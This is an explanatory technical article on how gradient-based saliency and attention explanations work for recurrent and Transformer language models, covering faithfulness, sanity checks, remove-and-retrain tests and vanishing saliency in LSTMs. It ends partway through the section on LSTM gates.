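# How reliable gradient-based saliency explanations are for recurrent and Transformer language models

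## What is a saliency explanation of a language model, and what would make it faithful?

A saliency explanation of a neural language model is a set of scores, one for each input word, that estimates how much each word contributed to one prediction. The scores come from gradients, which measure roughly how fast the model's output would change if the numbers that represent a word changed slightly. Researchers first developed these methods for convolutional networks that classify images, where the scores form a heat map over the pixels, and later applied them to networks that process text. Whether the scores describe what the model did depends a good deal on how the model is built, even though shading over a sentence is easy to read and believe.

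### The models

A language model predicts the next word in a text by assigning a probability to every possible word, based on the words before it. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To write text, a program picks a word from this distribution, adds it to the input and runs the model again. A chatbot produces a long answer by repeating these steps, and an ordinary saliency explanation covers a single run of the model.

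The input units are tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a learned list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers. This step makes gradients possible because anyone with access to the model can change the embedding of "flights" by a tenth of a percent and measure the effect on the output, which they couldn't do with the word itself.

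A recurrent network reads the embeddings one at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector that carries forward information about everything so far. At step $t$ it computes

$$h_t = g(Uh_{t-1} + We_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of the current word, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous state, $U$ and $W$ are learned weights, and $g$ is a simple nonlinear function. An early word can therefore influence a late prediction only by passing through every state in between. Jurafsky and Martin show the difficulty with the sentence "The flights the airline was canceling were full". To predict "were", the network has to carry the plural "flights" past the singular "airline", which stands closer to the verb.

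Simple recurrent networks do this badly. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) improves on them by keeping a second vector of context and using gates to manage it. A gate is a list of numbers, mostly close to 0 or 1, that the network computes from the current word and the previous state and multiplies into another vector. One gate erases parts of the old context, another selects new information to add, and a third controls how much of the context passes into the hidden state.

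In translation, each prediction has two inputs, the source sentence and the target prefix, which is the part of the translation already written. In an encoder–decoder model, the encoder reads the source sentence ("the green witch arrived") and the decoder writes the translation ("llegó la bruja verde") one word at a time. When the decoder predicts "verde", the source contains "green" and the prefix contains "llegó la bruja". An attribution that covers only the source omits the prefix, which the decoder also used.

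The simplest decoders received the source sentence as a single vector, the encoder's last hidden state, however long the sentence was. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed this bottleneck with attention. Before each new word, their decoder scores every source position for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the encoder's states:

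$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j.$$

The numbers $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention weights, with $i$ counting the words of the translation and $j$ the words of the source.

The Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, uses attention instead of recurrence. In each layer, every position builds its new vector partly from a weighted average over positions in the layer below, a step called self-attention. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) show the weights for the word "it" at the sixth layer of one model, with a high weight on "animal", the word "it" refers to. In a model that predicts the next word, each position can use only itself and earlier positions, but it can use them directly at any distance. Each layer also contains a small feedforward network and layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors. At the top, the model multiplies the final vector $h$ by a learned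 vector $W_y$ for each word $y$ in the vocabulary. The product, $\ell_y = h^\top W_y$, is the word's logit, and the softmax function converts all the logits into probabilities.

Translation Transformers still have a separate encoder and decoder. The decoder applies self-attention to the target prefix and cross-attention to the encoder's output (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*).

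### One prediction, several sets of scores

If a model reads "The flights the airline was canceling" and predicts "were", an attribution for this prediction is a list of six numbers, one per word in the prefix. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a general definition in which a function turns $d$ input features into one number, and an attribution is a vector of $d$ scores that distributes credit or blame for that number. More broadly, an explanation can also be a rule, a similar example, or a changed input that would have led to a different output.

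The definition applies to language models as well as image models, because a language model is a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post defending attribution, starts from this point. One can therefore take the logit of "were", compute its gradient with respect to each of the six embeddings, and reduce each gradient to a single score for its word. Both steps, computing the gradient and reducing it to a score, can be done in several ways.

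Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, applied three gradient-based methods to one Transformer's prediction of the word "are" after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" and got three different patterns of scores. Sarpong and Commey cite a larger comparison, by Krishna and colleagues, of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They attribute part of the disagreement to differences in what the methods compare the input with and in what counts as a feature being absent. Two methods can therefore disagree and both be correct, because they measure different quantities. But someone looking at a single heat map still doesn't know whether it shows which words the model used.

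Two other kinds of score are the usual alternatives to saliency. One is attention weights, which the model already computes and which look like an explanation. Bahdanau and colleagues interpreted the weights in their translation model as a soft alignment between source and target words. When the model translated "the man" as "l' homme", the weights for "l'" covered both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun.

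However, an attention weight belongs to a position, and the encoder's state at that position already contains information from the rest of the sentence. A large weight on the state above "man" is therefore not quite the same as a large weight on the word "man". Transformers add a practical problem, because they have several sets of attention weights in every layer and someone has to decide which ones to show.

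Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the idea on bidirectional LSTMs, which read text in both directions, for text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. In one negative film review, the learned weights were concentrated on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace then constructed a very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", and got practically the same prediction with everything else in the model fixed. They also measured how well attention weights agreed with other scores, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement with gradients averaged about 0.4 on a standard set of film-review sentences and only about 0.1 on a set of newsgroup posts. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, both figures rose to roughly 0.7, as one would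 expect if the mixing of words inside the hidden states had caused the low agreement.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each input, by manipulating a model after training. Finding such weights does not show that a trained model would produce them. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the constructed weights also performed less reliably than the learned ones, so the case against attention remained unproven. Attention weights are therefore still a possible explanation that has to be checked, and saliency scores should be treated the same way.

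The second rival is the deletion score: take a word out, run the model again and record the change. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write it as

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with word $i$ replaced by something that stands for its absence. They use the logit, while many other researchers use the probability. If blanking out "flights" lowered the probability of "were" from 0.6 to 0.1, say, the deletion score of "flights" would be 0.5.

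Deleting a word is a direct experiment on the model. It requires one extra run per word, whereas a single backward pass yields the gradients for all the words. Deletion can also produce strings that are rare in training data, such as "The the airline was canceling". Madsen and colleagues point out that the output on such an input partly reflects how the model extrapolates to strange text. Deletion can also understate a word's importance when another word supplies the same information. If a sentence contains two plural words and either would be enough to produce "were", deleting one at a time changes the output very little, and both words get scores near zero.

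A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a word, and a deletion score measures the effect of removing it, so the two are related. In the LSTMs that Jain and Wallace studied, they correlated more strongly with each other than attention did with either, by more than 0.2 on average. But they can disagree, because a gradient predicts the effect of removing a word only to the extent that the model is nearly linear between the original input and the input without that word, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure this.

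### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. If the model predicts "were", a heat map that shades "flights" is plausible because any English speaker can see that the verb has to agree with "flights", its subject. Whether the heat map is faithful depends on how the network made the prediction, not on English grammar.

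Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the silly ones, so they make better decisions with the system than without it. The maps of content words are plausible but completely unfaithful, because the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The example also shows that an explanation can help people do their jobs without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible kind for a judge who reads it alongside a prediction of reoffending.

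Conversely, a faithful explanation can look wrong. Suppose a network has learned to match the verb to the nearest noun, so that after "The flights the airline was canceling" it predicts "was" instead of "were". A faithful attribution would highlight "airline". This would look wrong to a reader, but it would be useful because it reveals the faulty rule.

Ding and Koehn may have found a real example of this. Given the text "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", a small Transformer correctly predicted that the next verb would be singular. The subject is "fact", but all three saliency methods gave the top score to "recovery". The scores alone cannot show whether the model based its correct prediction on the wrong noun or the three methods, which all rely on the same gradients, made the same mistake.

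Faithfulness is hard to measure directly because nobody has an independent record of the model's true reasoning to compare the explanation with. People cannot provide that record because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. Labels from human annotators do not help either, because they show how the model should reason rather than how it does.

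What researchers have instead is a set of assumptions about how reasoning shows up in behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg find three behind the existing tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations of such pairs should then be similar too.
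- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently of one another. Erasing the important parts should then change the prediction.

They do not endorse all of these, and the independence in the third is hard to reconcile with the redundant plurals above. They also think it is better to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input than whether it is faithful at all, because any explanation simplifies the model and will therefore fail on some input.

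Madsen and colleagues have since tried to formalize this idea. They call an attribution faithful with respect to a stated set of interventions, such as masking a word, if its scores predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance and the model's training has prepared it for the altered inputs. The second condition is demanding because most ordinary language models aren't trained on text with missing words. It also favors the team's employer, Guide Labs, whose own model is trained that way. Still, the definition is useful because it makes "faithful" a claim about particular experiments.

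In practice, researchers use four substitutes. They compare the scores with human annotation, such as hand-made word alignments or the grammatical subject of a verb. They run deletion tests, in which the prediction should change sharply when the top-scoring words are removed (comprehensiveness) and hold when only those words are kept (sufficiency); the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes measures of both as widely adopted. They run consistency tests, which check that the scores remain stable when a harmless substitution changes the input or when a smaller imitation replaces the model. Finally, they train a second model on the explanation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues, for example, give one translation model's attribution scores to a student model and measure how much the student's translations improve.

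The substitutes can give opposite results. Ding and Koehn used a quasi-recurrent network, a relative of the LSTM, and explained its prediction of a feminine pronoun after "The grandmother examined the grandson for injuries because". SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, ranked the two nouns as a person would, but the scores of other words shifted when "sister" and "groom" replaced the nouns. The plain gradient kept roughly the same ranking after a similar swap, but neither ranking fit the feminine pronoun.

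## How do the gradient methods work, and how reliable were they on image networks?

Saliency methods all start from the derivative of a model's output with respect to its input. They differ in where they compute the derivative and whether they alter it during backpropagation. These choices strongly affected the results when researchers tested the methods on image classifiers.

### From a derivative to a heat map

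Suppose an image classifier computed its score for the class "cat" as a weighted sum of the pixels. Nobody would need a saliency method, because the weights would already show how much each pixel counts. Deep networks are too nonlinear for that. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore approximated the network near one particular image $x_0$ by a weighted sum, using the first-order Taylor expansion:

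$$f(x) \approx f(x_0) + w^\top (x - x_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

Here $f$ is the score of the class and $w$ is its gradient. The absolute value of each entry of $w$ measures how much a small change to one pixel would affect the score. Backpropagation, which is used to train the network, also computes $w$.

The expansion is accurate only for very small changes. Using $w$ to measure importance also requires assuming that a feature that matters for small changes matters for large ones too. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) state this assumption explicitly in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*. Much of the trouble with gradients comes from cases where it is false.

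Each pixel in a colour image consists of three numbers (red, green and blue), so it has three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest absolute value. They then used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a public competition. They had never trained their system on object locations, and its five guesses per image missed the correct object and box for 46.4% of the images, compared with 29.9% for the winner. The plain gradient therefore contains some information about where an object is, which is evidence that the maps are plausible but not that they are faithful.

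### One score per word

In text, the colour problem is much bigger, because the gradient for one word has as many entries as its embedding.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, took the absolute value of every derivative and drew a heat map with a row for each word and a column for each dimension of the embedding. For the sentence "I hate the movie", three recurrent sentiment classifiers all had their highest values in the row for "hate". Adding up the absolute values in a row gives the gradient norm:

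$$\|g_i\|_1 = \sum_k |g_{ik}|, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i},$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of word $i$ and $k$ counts its dimensions. Li and colleagues also used the average instead of the sum, which ranks the words identically because every embedding has the same length. Other researchers use the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares.

Ding, Xu and Koehn thought there was a more principled way to do it, and started from the question of what in a text corresponds to a pixel. They chose the one-hot vector $z$, a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, which has a 1 for the word that is present and a 0 for all the others. Multiplying the embedding table $W$ by $z$ picks out a single row, the embedding of that word. One can therefore think of $z$ as a long strip of pixels with exactly one of them lit. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output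 with respect to the entry for word $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_v} = g_i \cdot W_v.$$

This yields a score for every word in the vocabulary, including the thousands that are not in the sentence. A black pixel can carry information about an image, but a 0 in $z$ only means that some other word is absent, so Ding and colleagues kept just the entry for the word that is there. Its row in the table is $e_i$, and the score becomes

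$$g_i \cdot e_i = \sum_k g_{ik}\, e_{ik}.$$

This is gradient × input. The derivation depends on imagining a word that is 99% present, which no language model receives as input. A second derivation of the same formula may be more persuasive. If we replace $e_i$ with a vector of zeros, the Taylor expansion predicts that the output will fall by $g_i \cdot e_i$. Gradient × input therefore estimates a deletion score with little compute, using the zero vector to represent the word's absence.

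The gradient norm and gradient × input can rank the same words in opposite orders. Suppose a toy model has embeddings with only two dimensions:

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient × input | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "flights" | (2, −1) | (0.5, 0.9) | 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 |
| "airline" | (1, 1) | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 |

"Airline" is five times as important as "flights" by gradient × input, but "flights" is almost three times as important as "airline" by the gradient norm. The Euclidean norm is about 1.03 for "flights" and 0.36 for "airline", so it agrees with the sum. The gradient for "flights" is large but almost at right angles to the embedding. Some small changes to the vector for "flights" would affect the output strongly, but shrinking it towards zero would not, because the effects along the two dimensions nearly cancel.

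Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient norm is never negative, so unlike gradient × input, it cannot distinguish a word that made "were" more likely from one that made it less likely. Ding and Koehn also tried a norm in preliminary work for their study of language models, but dropped it after it did much worse than gradient × input.

Multiplying the gradient by the input can hide features that matter. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, gradient × input is 0 at every pixel of the ball, so it can never highlight the ball. Word embeddings are rarely all zeros, but a word whose embedding has a small norm still gets a score closer to zero, other things being equal.

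There is one more choice to make, which is easy to overlook. Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit, while Ding, Xu and Koehn differentiated the probability. The two gradients are related by

$$\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial x} = p_y\left(\frac{\partial \ell_y}{\partial x} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial x}\right).$$

When the model is nearly certain of the word $y$, $p_y$ is close to 1, so the sum is close to $\partial \ell_y/\partial x$ and the bracket is close to zero. A model that is 99.9% sure of its next word therefore tends to have tiny probability gradients for every input word, however much it relied on that word.

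### Saturation, and two ways to average

The same thing can happen to a single feature inside a network, and there it does more damage. Take the function

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x),$$

which rises in step with $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 and the gradient is 0. Both the gradient norm and gradient × input are then 0 as well. Yet $x$ is the only input, and setting it to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. This is saturation: the feature has a large effect overall but no effect at the point where the gradient measures it. A word that is more than enough to settle a prediction could get a score near zero for this reason.

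Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by collecting gradients along the whole path from a baseline $\bar{x}$, which stands for an empty input, to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x}\, d\alpha.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and for text we add up the entries that belong to each word. In the toy function, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole output. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores always add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, so Integrated Gradients has conservation (the scores sum to the output) if the output is measured relative to the baseline's output. For a linear model with a baseline of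 zero, the method reduces to gradient × input.

The result depends on the baseline. If the path in the toy example starts at 1 instead of 0, it lies entirely in the flat region, so the score is 0. For images, the baseline is often a black image, but text has no obvious equivalent. The zero vector is a common choice for text, but the points between it and the embedding of "flights" generally aren't embeddings of any word.

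A computer also has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. With a single step, taken at the input, the toy score is 0 again, and with 25 evenly spaced steps it is 0.96. Sarpong and Commey list both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients with few steps as methods that can miss important features because of saturation.

SmoothGrad averages too, but Smilkov and colleagues designed it for a different problem. Plain gradient maps of images look noisy, with bright pixels scattered everywhere. To find out why, they took an image and moved it a tiny distance in a random direction. The images along the way looked identical to a person and the network classified all of them correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply from one to the next. Ordinary training does nothing to make derivatives vary smoothly, so the value at any one point may not mean much.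 They therefore averaged the maps over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

$M$ can be the plain gradient or any other saliency method. The maps looked better with noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 copies brought little visible improvement. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. They cautioned that the scattered pixels might accurately show what the network does, in which case smoothing would hide it.

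Ding, Xu and Koehn used SmoothGrad for translation, adding the noise to the embeddings, and found it crucial for their word alignments. They hoped it would help with saturation as well as noise. In the toy example, it helps only if the noise is large enough to move some copies onto the slope, below 1. With a standard deviation of 0.3, about 4 copies in 10,000 fall below 1, and the average gradient is still almost 0. With a standard deviation of 1, about 16% do, and the average gradient is 0.16.

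### Guided backpropagation

All the methods so far use true gradients, but guided backpropagation (Springenberg et al., 2014) changes the backward pass. It depends on a network component called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs $\max(0, y)$, so positive numbers pass through unchanged and negative ones become 0.

Let $y$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass, and $R$ the gradient that arrives at it on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation passes $R$ on if $y$ was positive and blocks it otherwise. An older method, DeconvNet, ignores $y$ and passes $R$ on only if $R$ is positive. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions:

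$$T = \mathbb{1}[y > 0]\;\mathbb{1}[R > 0]\; R.$$

For three units with inputs 3, −1 and 2 and incoming gradients 0.5, 0.8 and −0.4, ordinary backpropagation passes on 0.5, 0 and −0.4. DeconvNet passes on 0.5, 0.8 and 0, and guided backpropagation passes on 0.5, 0 and 0. Both of these methods discard negative gradients, which is meant to keep only the evidence in favour of the output.

Guided backpropagation often produces clean pictures with crisp outlines of the animal or object. In Smilkov and colleagues' comparison, its pictures were the sharpest, but they tended to fail on images with a uniform background. When an image contained two objects, the method also seemed the worst at separating the evidence for each.

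Guided backpropagation's rule applies only to ReLUs. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs mostly use smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, and in a network with no ReLUs guided backpropagation gives the plain gradient. The original Transformer has ReLUs in its feedforward layers but not in attention or layer normalisation, so the rule would change only part of the backward pass.

### What happens when the network is random

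Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a minimal test: a map that explains what a network has learned should look different if the network has learned nothing. They took trained image classifiers, including the large Inception v3, and replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, until all the weights were random. They compared the new map with the original at each stage.

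When Adebayo and colleagues altered a network's weights, plain gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps stayed the same under every alteration. In a second experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but only chance accuracy on new ones. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad again gave very different maps from those for networks trained on the true labels, whereas guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

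Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results when the network's layers were randomized from the top down. After several blocks of layers had become random, the bird in the picture was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value still resembled the original. But the signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird stayed visible because both methods multiply by the image, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image, especially if most of it is black. Text could have a similar problem. A random gradient tends to give larger scores, positive or negative, to words with longer embedding vectors, so the sizes of the scores may partly reflect the embedding table.

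Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. This is a good reason to distrust any method that people chose because its pictures looked convincing.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. With the bug fixed, randomizing the early layers does change the maps. Randomizing only the last layer does not, which is still a problem because that layer determines the final choice between classes.

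*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why this happens. Consider a convolutional network with one hidden layer, random weights and many filters, each applied to small patches of the image. A filter is active on a patch only if their dot product is positive, meaning that they point in roughly the same direction. The plain gradient adds up the active filters with positive and negative weights, which cancel and leave random noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive weights, so it averages many vectors that point roughly towards the patch, and the average points almost exactly towards it. Doing this for every patch reconstructs the image, regardless of which class is being explained.

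In a trained network the reconstruction is only partial. The convolutional layers have learned to filter out patches that lack edges or other useful patterns, so the background disappears and the object remains. Nie and colleagues confirmed the insensitivity to class in a trained VGG-16 network. They altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

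Sixt and colleagues found that a group of methods with modified backward passes fails in a similar way, including several common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). These methods pass a quantity called relevance down from the output, and many pass down only positive relevance. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices tends to map every input to the same direction.

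A small example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other unit in that layer. The relevance starts either all on the left unit, (1, 0), or all on the right, (0, 1). After one layer, the two cases are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). After five, they are (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so the map at the bottom is practically the same whatever the top of the network computed.

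Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using an index of image similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. The index was very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The true gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients avoid this problem because the true gradient contains negative numbers that keep the directions distinct. Of the modified methods, only DeepLIFT passed. It passes back differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance mix. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found a consistent result on images, where the maps from every method that left the gradients unmodified changed when the weights were randomized.

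Researchers disagree somewhat about how much these tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the images and the task. Its experiments used images with more than one object and networks that had learned to classify by only one of them. Guided backpropagation passed in this setting, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from the maps of a random network. Ordinary test photographs often show a single object, so any method that outlines it will look right for a trained network but seem to fail the test, since its map will look much the same for a random one.

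I think one can reconcile these findings.

Guided backpropagation leaves out objects that a network's trained layers have learned to filter out, but it does badly at showing why the network preferred one class to another. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly concludes that modified backward passes show the input information behind a decision but do not score the inputs. This is a serious limitation for language models, because the question is often why a model predicted "were" and not "was", and a method that draws the same map for both cannot explain the choice.

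### Removing pixels and retraining

A saliency map can change completely whenever the network's weights change and still highlight the wrong pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to measure whether the highlighted pixels matter.

A problem with deletion tests, the obvious approach, is that images full of blanks, like sentences with missing words, may confuse a network simply because they are strange. Hooker and colleagues demonstrated this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their network classified 76.68% of intact images correctly, but only 0.5% after they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels. A new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there.

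Their test, remove-and-retrain, therefore works as follows:

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with one saliency method.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged images, five for each setting.
4. Measure accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower it is, the better the method found the informative pixels.

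The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random, on three image datasets and however many pixels were removed. They also did no better than an edge detector. Ordinary SmoothGrad took 15 times the computation but did not improve these methods, and it made the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients perform worse. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. Squaring the gradients without using noisy copies did only slightly better than random.

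In a separate experiment on small images, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also found that Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did poorly. Accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Methods with smoother maps did much better, and smoothing one of the other maps improved its result, which suggested that the test might simply reward smoothness.

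*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) showed that the benchmark's scores depend on how the removed pixels are arranged. It compared two ways of removing half of each image in a set of bird photographs, neither of which used the network. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole. The paper also tested blurring the maps of various saliency methods. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the scores in 76 of 81 comparisons.

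The success of the squared and variance versions of SmoothGrad is therefore hard to interpret. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, a difference that raises their scores on this test. The bias does less to explain the plain gradient's poor result, because the random pixels that beat it were also scattered. Retraining raises another problem, because the network being tested is no longer the one that the maps explain. The test shows which pixels carry information about the label that other pixels don't supply, but the original network may have relied on different ones.

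These methods had a mixed record even on image networks, for which researchers designed them. The true gradients depended on what the network had learned but did not clearly identify the pixels that mattered. Guided backpropagation produced the best-looking maps but was the least informative about the choice between classes.

### The move to translation models

Ding, Xu and Koehn also tried guided backpropagation on translation models in a preliminary study. They report that it "did not work well for our problem", but give no figures. They suspected that the method suffered because language networks have more nonlinearities than the mostly convolutional networks of computer vision, and left this for others to investigate. Their explanation seems reasonable, because a gradient is a linear approximation and should get worse as a network gets less linear.

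Nie and colleagues found that the clean pictures guided backpropagation produces on image networks depend on local connections, where each filter covers only a small patch. When they ran it on a random network in which every hidden unit was connected to every pixel, they got noise. On a smaller image, even 70,000 fully connected hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters. Recurrent networks and Transformers don't have these local connections, so they may lack part of what made guided backpropagation look good on images, along with many of the ReLUs.

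Sixt and colleagues expected methods that pass down only positive relevance to have trouble in recurrent networks too. The backward pass unrolls a recurrent network into a deep network with one copy of the layer for each word. Each copy multiplies the relevance by another matrix, so the relevance that reaches an early word in a long sentence has been multiplied many times. Their theory predicts that it will converge to a single direction, but they did not measure how quickly this happens in an LSTM.

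## What does recurrence do to the gradient that reaches an early word?

An ordinary gradient also picks up one factor for every step back through a recurrent network. If the text has $T$ words and the output $f$ depends on the last hidden state, the chain rule gives the gradient for word $t$ as

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_t} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_T}\left(\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\right)\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial e_t}.$$

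Each factor in the brackets is a Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every number in one hidden state with respect to every number in the previous one. The gradient for the last word contains none of these factors, and the gradient for a word 50 places earlier contains 50.

With a single hidden unit, each Jacobian is a single number. If that number is 0.9 at every step, the gradient for a word 50 places back is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, times the gradient for the last word. If it is 1.1, the earlier word's gradient is about 117 times the last word's. The shrinking is called the vanishing gradient problem, and it makes recurrent networks hard to train. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) uses the term vanishing saliency for its effect on explanations.

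### Forgotten words and hidden words

A tiny gradient for an early word can be correct when little of that word remains in the network's final state. In a one-unit network that follows the rule $h_t = 0.9h_{t-1} + e_t$ and outputs its final state, a first word with input value 1 contributes about 0.005 to the output 50 steps later. The gradient is also about 0.005, and deleting the word lowers the output by the same amount.

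If the rule is instead $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1} + 3e_t)$, and the first word is 1 and all the others are 0, the state jumps to 0.995 and stays there. If the first word had been −1, the state would have ended at −0.995, and without a first word it would have stayed at 0. The output therefore depends entirely on the first word, and the deletion score is 0.995. But tanh is almost flat where its output is 0.995, so each Jacobian is only about 0.03, and after 50 steps the gradient is below $10^{-70}$.

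Recurrence makes the saturation problem much worse by multiplying one small slope by the next. Even Integrated Gradients fails here in practice. Its scores would add up to 0.995 if one could compute the integral exactly, but nearly all of the output's rise happens in the first $10^{-20}$ of the path from the zero baseline, which is too small a stretch for any practical number of steps to sample.

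The gradient is close to zero in both networks, even though one has lost the information about the word and the other's output depends only on that word. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a deletion experiment or a task with a known answer.

### How the gates of an LSTM forget and hide

An LSTM carries its memory $c_t$ forward by multiplication and addition:

$$c_t = F_t \odot c_{t-1} + I_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = O_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

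$F_t$, $I_t$ and $O_t$ are the forget, input and output gates, and $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new content, which is the output of a tanh. Each step back along the memory multiplies the gradient by that step's forget gate. If the gate stays at 0.99, 61% of the gradient remains after 50 steps.

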